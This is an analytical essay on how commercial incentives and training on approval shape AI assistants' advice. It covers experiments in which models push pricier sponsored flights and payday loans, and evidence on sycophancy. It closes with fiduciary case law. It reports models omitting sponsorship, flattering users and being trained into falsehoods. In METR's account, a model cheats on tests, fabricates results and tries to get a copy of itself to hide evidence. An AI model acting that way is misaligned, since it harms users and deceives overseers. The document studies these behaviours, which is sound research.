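Wu and colleagues tested models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Most of the experiments concerned a flight from New York to Mumbai. In each trial, they chose the sponsoring airlines at random, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results. They gave the model one sponsored flight, priced between 1,200 and 1,500, and one unsponsored flight, priced between 500 and 699. They describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but these ranges make it 1.7 to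 3 times as expensive.

In the first experiment, the model had to recommend one of the two flights. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, averaged over types of user and levels of reasoning. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen 3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Two other wordings of the company's instruction made no statistically significant difference.

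Users' apparent wealth affected the models' recommendations. The prompts described some users as, for example, neurosurgeons or partners in consulting firms, and others as warehouse or fast-food workers. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of the wealthier users and 49% of the poorer ones. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus.

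The paper gives three different rates for Gemini 3 Pro with poorer users: 27% in the introduction, 0% in the main results and 8% in an appendix. The appendix is probably right, because only its figures, 8% for poorer users and 65% for wealthier ones, yield both the 57-point gap and the 37% average.

Wealth may not explain the whole difference, because the wealthier users were travelling for reasons such as attending a concert or visiting friends, while the poorer ones had to deal with a problem at home or help a relative. A model might have been more careful with someone in trouble, whatever her income. In any case, a surgeon who can afford twice the price has not agreed to pay it just by asking for a flight. Wu and colleagues warn that people might pretend to be richer or poorer to get better advice from a chatbot.

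Letting a model reason before it answered did not reliably protect users from sponsored recommendations. For poorer users, reasoning lowered the average rate of these recommendations by 9 percentage points, but the margin of error was 10.5 points, so there may have been no real effect. For wealthier users, it raised the rate by 17.5 points, with a margin of error of 10.4. Claude 4.5 Opus was an exception. Its rate was close to zero with extended reasoning, so its 28% average across both settings implies a rate of about 56% without it.

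### Weighing the user's loss against the company's commission

These rates do not show why a model favours a sponsor. It might care about the company's income, give too little weight to the user's loss, or simply follow the instruction. To separate these influences, Wu and colleagues used the trials that stated the website's commission, in which they also varied the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They fitted this equation to each model's choices:

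Log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (p − s)/w + γ × r × s

Here s is the price of the sponsored flight, p the price of the other one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor, while β and γ measure how much it responds to the user's loss and the company's commission. Wu and colleagues rescaled the loss and the commission by how much each typically varies, so β and γ can be compared.

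The table gives the results for some of the models when they reasoned before answering. It expresses α as a probability.

| Model | Basic tendency (α) | Weight on user's loss (β) | Weight on commission (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.09 | 2.57 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.00 | −0.12 | −0.35 |

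If the user's loss shrinks by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity varies), the odds of recommending the sponsored flight rise about thirteenfold for Gemini 3 Pro and roughly double for GPT-5.1. If the commission grows by one standard deviation, the odds rise by about 40% for GPT-5.1 and hardly at all for Gemini. Grok recommended the sponsored flight almost every time, so neither the loss nor the commission could make much difference.

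Most models therefore responded more to the user's loss than to the size of the commission. Even so, a model that ignores the size of the commission may impose a large loss on the customer for a tiny gain to the website. If a sponsored flight costs $1,350, another costs $600 and the commission is 1%, a customer who buys the sponsored flight loses $750 and the website earns $13.50. The high basic tendencies suggest that many models were following the instruction to favour sponsors without calculating its value to the website or the customer.

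The equation leaves most of the variation unexplained. For most models, it scored below 0.1 on a scale where 0 means it predicts no better than the model's average rate and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The signs and rough sizes of the weights are informative, but small differences between models are not.

Wu and colleagues also tested the models with users who could afford only the cheaper flight. The models still recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight 21% of the time on average. This rate is lower than in the main experiment, but the drop may not reflect concern for the customer, because a user who cannot pay for a ticket brings in no commission. When users could afford neither flight, the average was 32%. In that situation, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the sponsored flight to 93% of poorer users and all wealthier users.

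### Telling a model to serve only the customer

A company worried by these results might tell its assistant to put customers first. Wu and colleagues tested this by leaving the request to favour sponsors in the prompt and adding one of three instructions: to act only in the customer's best interests, to act only in the website's, or to consider both equally.

Most models moved in the intended direction, although many still recommended the sponsored flight some of the time when told to serve only the customer. In all but one case, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, whichever sentence the researchers added. Their rates often exceeded 90% even when they were told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended reasoning became much less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, even when told to serve only the website.

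Wu and colleagues do not explain why these models reacted as they did. The explicit mention of competing interests may have drawn attention to the sponsorship, and different models may have resolved the contradiction in different ways. A company could add such a sentence in good faith and make its assistant less loyal, and it would find out only by testing the assistant afterwards.

The size of the effect is uncertain for some models. For DeepSeek-R1, the paper reports rates of 3% to 50% for wealthier users and 51% to 99% for poorer ones. This reverses the pattern in the paper's main results, so the researchers may have switched the "wealthier" and "poorer" labels in one place.

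### Unrequested suggestions, missing facts and harmful loans

Making a model choose between two flights is a crude test, because a real assistant can mention both. In the second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight on a non-sponsoring airline. The model also had information about the more expensive sponsored flight. The researchers recorded whether it mentioned the sponsored flight, and used another model, GPT-4o, to judge how it described the two flights and whether it left anything out.

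The next table compares five of the newer models. The first column repeats the averages from the first experiment. The next three columns give the lowest and highest rates across user types and reasoning levels, taken from the paper's detailed tables. The figures for favourable descriptions and undisclosed sponsorship cover only conversations in which the model mentioned the sponsored flight. The last column comes from a separate experiment on loans.

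| Model | Recommended the more expensive flight | Mentioned the sponsor unasked | Described it more favourably | Did not disclose the sponsorship | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% | Over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 53–77% | 61–76% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 18–51% | 81–99% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% | Over 60% |
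| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

The paper's abstract gives a rate of 94% for GPT-5.1, but that is its highest rate in any one condition, and the model's average is 88%. For Claude 4.5 Opus with reasoning, the text gives rates of 28% for poorer users and 50% for wealthier ones, while the detailed table gives 56% and 69%.

Mentioning an alternative is not disloyal in itself, and a traveller would be glad to hear of a cheaper flight, but the sponsored flight here always cost much more. Grok still described it as the better one in nearly every conversation. Because the researchers assigned sponsors at random, an even-handed model would have done so in at most half of the conversations, and less often once it took price into account.

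The researchers found no false statements about prices, journey times or stops. Models misled users mainly by leaving things out. On average, they omitted the sponsorship in 65% of the conversations where they mentioned the sponsored flight, and the price in 21%. Omitting the price was mostly a problem with older or weaker models, such as GPT-3.5, but Qwen 3 Next did so in up to 49% of these conversations.

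Claude 4.5 Opus always gave the price and rarely described the sponsored flight in flattering terms, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. The company had not instructed it to, so the omission may have been a default rather than an attempt to deceive. Either way, the traveller would not learn of the sponsorship, though people might not use that information if they had it.

In the third experiment, some users asked for help with a maths problem while the model's instructions named companies that sell study help. The models could promote these companies if they judged it necessary for the user's benefit. All of them tried to solve the problem themselves, which made a referral pointless. Grok 4.1 Fast still recommended a sponsor in 47% of its answers, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did. Reasoning increased the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 13% to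 74%.

Other users were short of money for rent, a car repair or a brother's insulin, or had just gambled away their savings. The sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, often to people with poor credit. The instructions again allowed promotion only for the user's benefit. Every model except Claude 4.5 Opus suggested a lender more than 60% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next always did so with little or no reasoning.

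GPT-5.1 never recommended an unnecessary tutor, but it suggested a payday lender in 71% of cases. A model that does not promote one kind of sponsor may therefore promote another that does much more harm. A booking company could not conclude from a good result with tutoring that its assistant will treat travellers well.

All these users were fictional, and nobody bought a ticket or took out a loan. Price was the main difference between the flights, whereas real travellers also care about times and comfort. In one version of the first experiment, the prompt also included an instruction to add nothing to the recommendation, so models had no opportunity to mention the cheaper flight or the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues introduced the company's interest only through written instructions. A provider could also train a model to favour sponsors, which might have different effects.

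The models tested are no longer their developers' newest, and their results are a poor basis for predicting how later models will behave, because the effect of model size differed between families. Larger Claude and Gemini models favoured users more than smaller ones did, larger GPT models slightly more, and larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models less. The experiments still show that a mild commercial request, without any order to deceive, can change the recommendations of many capable models.

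### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI instead sells advertising space next to ChatGPT's answers. In January 2026, it said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would not influence answers, and that it would label the advertisements clearly and keep them separate from the answers. It began testing them in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month there. More expensive plans have no advertisements. By 11 August, OpenAI had also launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

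OpenAI does not show advertisements near sensitive topics such as health and politics, or to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be. If its rules work as described, a traveller who asked ChatGPT for the best flight to Lisbon could get a recommendation for the 200-euro ticket and see an advertisement for the 380-euro one underneath. She would lose nothing by ignoring the advertisement. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, by contrast, the sponsor's interest was part of the instructions that produced the recommendation.

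The main argument for advertising is that someone has to pay for the computing. OpenAI says hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and income from advertisements lets it offer better free and low-cost services with fewer limits on use. This is a serious benefit for people who cannot afford a subscription. The company adds that advertisements can help small businesses find customers and help users discover products they want. People on the free plan can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages a day, which at least makes part of the trade-off visible.

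OpenAI separates advertisements from answers, but it uses conversations to choose which advertisements to show. It matches what advertisers submit with the topic of the current chat and the user's past chats and earlier reactions to advertisements. Users can switch off personalisation, and advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, which protects users from having their conversations passed on. But OpenAI can still earn money from what users say while asking for help, so it has an interest in how much they reveal.

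An advertiser's payment can also give the provider a reason to change an answer that never mentions the advertiser. Suppose someone asks what to cook for dinner. An advertisement for grocery delivery is more useful if the recipe calls for unusual ingredients than if it uses what she already has in the kitchen. This incentive would exist even if every advertisement were perfectly labelled. OpenAI says that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and nothing in its account of the system suggests that it adjusts recipes to suit advertisers.

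OpenAI has also promised that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". This addresses the most direct version of the problem, which is lengthening conversations for their own sake. But a company that shows advertisements in conversations still earns more when people have more conversations, so its business model creates the incentive that the promise restrains.

The separation may become harder to maintain as the product develops. OpenAI has suggested that users could soon ask an advertisement questions before deciding what to buy. If the Lisbon traveller asked one whether a cheaper flight was available, a loyal adviser would tell her about the 200-euro ticket, but the airline paying for the advertisement would prefer that she not hear about it. She could see from a label who had paid, but she might still expect the honest answer she gets elsewhere in ChatGPT.

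Critics doubt that outsiders can verify the company's promises. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users cannot audit whether a model's training has subtly favoured one product. This is a fair objection to relying on trust alone, but not evidence that OpenAI has favoured any product. Researchers could check whether advertisements affect the answers by sending the same questions to free accounts with advertisements on and off, but this would not detect a preference that the company had built into the model for all users.

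In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the trial had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed the advertisements. These results are encouraging for the company, but they are little evidence of whether answers have changed. Users can't easily notice a change, because they don't see what ChatGPT would have told them without advertising.

### Refusing advertisements, and selling in one's own shop

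Anthropic has taken the opposite position. In *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, the company acknowledges that advertising encourages competition, helps people discover products and pays for free services such as email. But it argues that advertising does not belong in conversations with Claude, which it wants to "act unambiguously in our users' interests". It has ruled out sponsored links beside conversations and, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free*, advertisers' influence on answers and unrequested product placements.

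Anthropic gives two main reasons. Its analysis of conversations with Claude found that a significant share concern sensitive or deeply personal matters. It also believes advertising would reward a provider for increasing engagement, even when a short answer would be more useful. The weekend trip example gives the second reason some support, since advertising can make extra messages profitable, whereas under a flat subscription they cost the provider money.

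The policy removes one source of conflict, but others remain. Anthropic sells subscriptions and competes with OpenAI, so it has a commercial reason to present advertising as a threat to trust. A company that depends on subscriptions also gains when customers renew or upgrade, whether or not they need to. And a provider without advertising may offer less to people who cannot pay, a problem that OpenAI's policy is meant to reduce.

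Shopping assistants combine several of these interests. Wu and colleagues include Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, among the assistants that have to balance customers' satisfaction against company profits. Amazon sells its own products alongside those of other companies, charges those companies fees and sells them advertising. When a customer asks Rufus for the best kettle, Amazon may therefore earn more from some answers than from others.

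That gives Amazon an incentive to steer customers, but does not prove that Rufus does so. In the airline case, GAO had evidence that the order of flights changed what travel agents booked, and in the Schwab case the SEC had the company's internal analyses. For an assistant like Rufus, comparable evidence could come from Amazon's records of what it earns on each recommendation, or from testing the assistant with repeated requests to see whether it favours more profitable products when cheaper ones are just as good.

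## Conflicts produced by training on approval and on scores

An assistant can work against a traveller even when its provider earns the same from every flight. Suppose she has found a cheap route to Lisbon with 40 minutes to change planes in Madrid, and asks the assistant whether that is long enough. The assistant could praise her find and tell her not to worry, or it could warn her that three in ten travellers miss this connection and suggest a later one for 30 euros more. If she misses her plane, a new ticket will cost 250 euros, so following the reassuring advice would cost her 75 euros on average.

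People who rate answers for a developer usually do so right after reading them, before they can know whether a traveler who followed the advice caught the plane. The ratings in this table are invented.

| Answer | Average rating on reading (out of 5) | Average rating after the trip | Average extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 4.6 | 3.8 | 75 euros |
| Cautious | 3.9 | 4.0 | 30 euros |

After the trip, seven in ten travellers who got the reassuring answer have had no trouble and rate it 5, while the other three rate it 1. Everyone who got the cautious answer rates it 4. The reassuring answer therefore averages 3.8 after the trip, lower than the cautious answer, although it scores higher when people rate the answers as soon as they read them.

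Training can turn a moderate preference among raters into a nearly fixed habit. Developers often show raters two answers and ask which is better. If 70% choose the reassuring one, a standard reward model (the program that learns to predict people's ratings) will score it about 0.85 higher than the cautious one, because 0.85 is the natural logarithm of 70/30. If β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its original behaviour, the ideal result of training on these scores is:

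New odds of the reassuring answer = original odds × exp(0.85/β)

An assistant that originally gave the two answers equally often would give the reassuring one 84% of the time if β is 0.5, and 99% if β is 0.2. With the weaker penalty, almost no traveller would receive the warning, even though three in ten raters preferred it.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured this gap between approval and results in a simulated shop. Each customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose from three products. The chatbot had a table of the products' features and prices, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing had a utility of 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature had −1. Otherwise, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product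 divided by the price the customer paid. The Lisbon traveller who buys the 380-euro ticket instead of the equivalent 200-euro one would score 0.53.

A large language model played the customers and rated their conversations with the chatbot. As training on these immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose but utility fell below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the trained chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

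Liang and colleagues then postponed the rating until after a simulated outcome, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The simulated customer first decides what to buy. A language model predicts what would happen next, such as whether the product meets the customer's needs, and the rater judges the conversation knowing the predicted outcome. They argue that the simulation need not be perfect, because its errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot cannot make the simulated outcome look better by exaggerating, so it has no incentive to exaggerate.

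In another test, 200 people each received a shopping requirement and talked to a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. They rated the chatbot twice, and those who bought a product learned between the two ratings whether it met the requirement.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
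| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between people's first rating and how well they had done.

The experiment was simpler than real shopping. Participants chose from a few questions, read replies the chatbot had generated in advance, and shopped to meet an assigned requirement rather than a need of their own. The chatbots ran on small models and were trained without human raters. The large difference in regret is still good evidence that the timing of feedback matters.

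Hindsight also helps only with failures that the outcome reveals. It would not improve the feedback of the traveller who bought the 380-euro ticket, because flying to Lisbon would not show her the fare she missed.

### How OpenAI released a sycophantic model

Researchers had connected human ratings to sycophancy before this experiment. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested whether five AI assistants matched their answers to users' views, gave way to users on factual questions or repeated users' mistakes, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They also examined the ratings that developers train on. According to *Sweet Talkers* (2026), they found that both human raters and the models trained to imitate them often rated a sycophantic answer above a truthful correction. Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Williams and colleagues on optimising models for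 user feedback as evidence of reward hacking in language models.

OpenAI encountered the problem in April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

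OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. It had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no test for it that could stop a release. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". On 28 April, it began to restore the earlier version.

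The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on much the same evidence. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so a model trained to earn more thumbs-up clicks was likely to do well whether or not its advice had improved. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer, but they did not depend on those clicks.

Under Lange's distinction between care and loyalty, the release looks like a failure of care. OpenAI had a commercial interest in pleasing users, but it withdrew the update within days of discovering the problem. This is the company's own account, and it contains no figures for how much each change contributed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the thumbs-up data was the main cause.

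### Where sycophancy starts

Lange regards sycophancy as a systematic product of RLHF that would arise whatever a developer's source of revenue. Newer evidence suggests that much of it can begin before RLHF. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three small models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training: predicting text, imitating example answers, and learning from raters' preferences.

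Yang and colleagues gave each copy three tests, for nine comparisons in total. The tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and protected users' self-image. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores afterward.

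One model, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions 72% of the time after learning to predict text, 80% after imitating examples and 82% after preference training. The largest increase, to 94%, came when its developers trained it on tasks with verifiable answers, a stage that did not use people's approval as its reward.

These results are a serious problem for the view that human raters are the main cause of sycophancy, but approval could still affect models indirectly. Developers, including OpenAI, often take some of their example answers from existing models, and a model trained on flattering answers may learn to flatter. The three developers also used published collections of preferences, whereas OpenAI used clicks from its own customers. Results from small open models may not apply to a commercial product that its provider repeatedly adjusts in response to such clicks.

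Yang and colleagues suggest that developers' choice of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' preferences are. If so, a provider could not excuse a flattering assistant by claiming that it just gives people what they want.

### What sycophancy does to users

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University published one of the main experiments on users in *Science* in March 2026. According to Lee's (2026) Korean-language article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), the researchers compared the advice of 11 models with human advice. The comparison included about 2,000 internet forum stories in which most readers had concluded that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these stories.

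In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. On one exploratory measure, 50% apologised or admitted fault after using the sycophantic model, compared with 75% without it. Yet participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

Reports conflict on the study's best-known figure. 24 Chasa's *Проучване*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, states that the models approved of users' behaviour nearly 50% more often than people did, but Lee argues that the difference is 49 percentage points. The human rate was 39%, so the models' average would be about 58% on the first reading and 88% on the second. Lee also reports a rate of 94% for one of Meta's models, 55 points above the human average, which fits the second reading better.

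Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people like an assistant that resists them. They compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement and keep its answers unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two others were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and the fourth received no such instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the version without these instructions 60% and the strongly agreeable version 9%.

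In one study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and in another, 198 people each used one to improve their emails. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. A developer that trained on their satisfaction would therefore have a reason to move away from the version that was most accurate under pressure. However, participants did not rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the uninstructed one.

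The harm was also less clear than in Cheng's experiments. The version people used did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or the quality of their finished emails. With about 50 people per version in each study, modest effects could easily have gone unnoticed. Unlike the others, the objective version was also instructed to point out flaws in users' reasoning. Participants may have disliked the criticism more than the accuracy, and a tactful version might have lost less approval.

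Other studies suggest that sycophancy can make users overconfident. According to Naveed and Fain, Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. *SWAY* (2026) cites evidence that sycophantic models can make users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. A traveller who becomes surer of her itinerary is less likely to check it.

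No single score shows how sycophantic a model is. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that two established tests ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Google's Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. One test mostly measures whether a model gives in to users on facts, and the other whether it protects their self-image. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise a good result on one test while its model did badly on another. Researchers also commonly use an AI model to score the answers, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites the concern that they seldom check its scores against people's perceptions.

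### Competing for an audience

A developer can train a model on an audience's choices as well as its ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Llama and Qwen, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty people simulated by another language model read two messages about the same subject and chose between them. El and Zou trained each model on the messages that won a majority. In the version shown here, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

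They then compared each trained model with its untrained version. A win rate of 50% would mean training had made no difference. A separate AI model checked the messages for false or misleading content.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Problem | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
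| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Both persuasiveness and falsehood increased in five of the six rows, although the models were prompted to remain truthful. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. The audience saw only the sales pitches, so an invented detail could win a customer with little risk of losing one. A real buyer might discover the truth when the product arrived, but by then her choice would already have been used as training data.

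The paper's abstract makes some of these effects sound larger and more closely linked than they are. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which corresponds to Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training methods. Its election figures combine results from different models. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false, so greater popularity does not always come with more deception.

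El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the false claims were the reason.

The paper describes a "race to the bottom", but its experiment included no rival companies adjusting to each other over time. Such a race is plausible where customers choose before they can judge quality. A booking site whose assistant warned about tight connections might lose business to one that reassured everyone, and so have a commercial reason to stop the warnings. But it could gain business if travellers who missed their planes left the other site and told their friends.

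### Agents that pursue the score

Agents that carry out tasks often learn from automatic checks instead of people's opinions. A developer might have an agent write software, run tests on it, and reward the agent when the software passes. Flattery is useless here, but reward hacking is still possible if the tests have a weakness.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this behaviour when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. It considers a model to be cheating if it exploits flaws in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public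 model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

The evaluators then had to decide how to count those attempts. Suppose an agent tries ten tasks, solves three, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators discard the four tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR faced the same choice with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
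|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. The score varies from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how one treats cheating, so it no longer reliably measures the work it was meant to represent.

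The same behaviour could harm someone who relies on the agent. A customer who orders software and is told that it passed every test may not know how it passed. Invented results are useless to a researcher even if they score well, and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, quoted by the trade publication R&D World, acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

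METR does not trace the cheating to a particular stage of training. Training on scores is a plausible cause, because it rewards every undetected way of passing a test, but METR's evaluation mainly measured the model's abilities and did not test this explanation. METR also believes that the wording of the task and the surrounding prompts can influence how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR states that this review did not change its conclusions.

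### How far a learned aim resembles a private interest

A commission pushes an adviser's mistakes in a consistent direction, and training can do the same to an AI assistant's. After Liang and colleagues trained their chatbot on immediate ratings in a shop, it did slightly worse than the original model on general tests of truthfulness and sycophancy, which suggests that its habits had spread beyond shopping.

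Concealment strengthens the resemblance. METR mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. If a human employee did this, his employer would infer that he had something to protect.

However, a private interest is usually more stable than the behaviour in these experiments. An adviser on commission still wants the money after a client asks him to be frank. Naveed and Fain raised their model's accuracy under pressure from 60% to 82% by changing only its instructions. This suggests that the model's readiness to give in depended heavily on its assigned role, although instructions might suppress a lasting tendency without removing it.

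A model may also agree with people because it learned from examples in which assistants were agreeable, rather than because it seeks approval. Such a model might flatter even a user who hates flattery, while one that sought approval would be more likely to detect her dislike and start disagreeing with her. Both would praise an ordinary user's bad plan, so researchers cannot distinguish them by counting sycophantic answers. They would have to vary what earns approval and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

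The comparison with a private interest is therefore more useful for predicting when advice will be unreliable than for explaining why. An investigator can find a commission in a contract but has to infer a learned aim from the model's behaviour, and a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was overt enough for OpenAI to detect. METR warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may just have become better at evading detection, and that outside evaluators could not rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

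## The duty of loyalty and whether it binds AI providers

For centuries, courts have restrained people who profit from a position of trust, mainly through the duty of loyalty. English judges developed a strict form of this duty for trustees, who hold property for someone else, and also applied it to company directors, solicitors and other agents. A court cannot order a language model to give up an aim it picked up in training, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty of loyalty binds the companies behind AI systems.

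### A market lease and a textile company

The classic statement of the strict rule is *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A man who held a lease on the profits of a market left his estate to a trustee to hold for a child. Before the lease ran out, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the child's benefit, and the landlord refused. Because the lease covered only the market's profits, the landlord could not seize goods if the rent went unpaid. He would have had to rely on a promise to pay, and a child's promise would not have been binding. The trustee then took the new lease for himself.

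The Lord Chancellor ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and hand over the profits he had made since the renewal. He did not accuse the trustee of fraud, and he admitted that it might seem hard that the trustee was the only person who could not have the lease. But he thought it "very obvious what would be the consequence" of allowing trustees to keep such leases. He did not spell out the consequence, but a trustee who could take over a lease whenever the landlord refused the child would have little reason to argue with the landlord, and the child could hardly prove afterwards that the trustee had not tried.

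In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held two men liable although they had made a trust's beneficiaries richer. The family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in Lester & Harris, a struggling textile company. Thomas Boardman was the trust's solicitor and Tom Phipps was one of its beneficiaries. In December 1956 they attended the company's annual meeting on the trust's behalf and tried and failed to get Phipps elected as a director. Boardman then suggested buying control of the company. Fox, one of the trustees, would not consider letting the trust buy the shares "under any circumstances", so Boardman and Phipps made an offer with their own money. They acquired 14,567 shares through a single agreement.

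They planned to sell many of the company's assets and keep only the profitable parts of the business. The plan worked, and Wikipedia's account of *Boardman v Phipps* puts the trust's gain at £47,000 and the two men's at £75,000. Fox later testified that he had been "only too glad" of their purchase. But Tom's brother John, who was entitled to five-eighteenths of their father's estate, sued for the same fraction of the two men's profits (about £20,800 on these figures) and won in all three courts.

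Boardman and Phipps had learned about the company, and got the chance to buy it, while representing the trust. The three judges in the majority did not fully agree on why this made the two men liable. Lord Cohen thought information was not really property, but held Boardman liable because he had obtained it through his position. Lord Hodson and Lord Guest thought information could be property in a suitable case. Fully informed consent would have excused the two men, but Fox's enthusiasm did not amount to that.

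### Giving up the profit

Lawyers usually divide the duty of loyalty into two rules. Under the no-conflict rule, a fiduciary must not put herself in a position where her duty and her interest may conflict. Under the no-profit rule, she must not profit from her position without informed consent. In *Phipps v Boardman*, Lord Upjohn treated the no-profit rule as part of the wider no-conflict rule. He dissented from the result because he thought liability required a "real sensible possibility of conflict", and he saw none.

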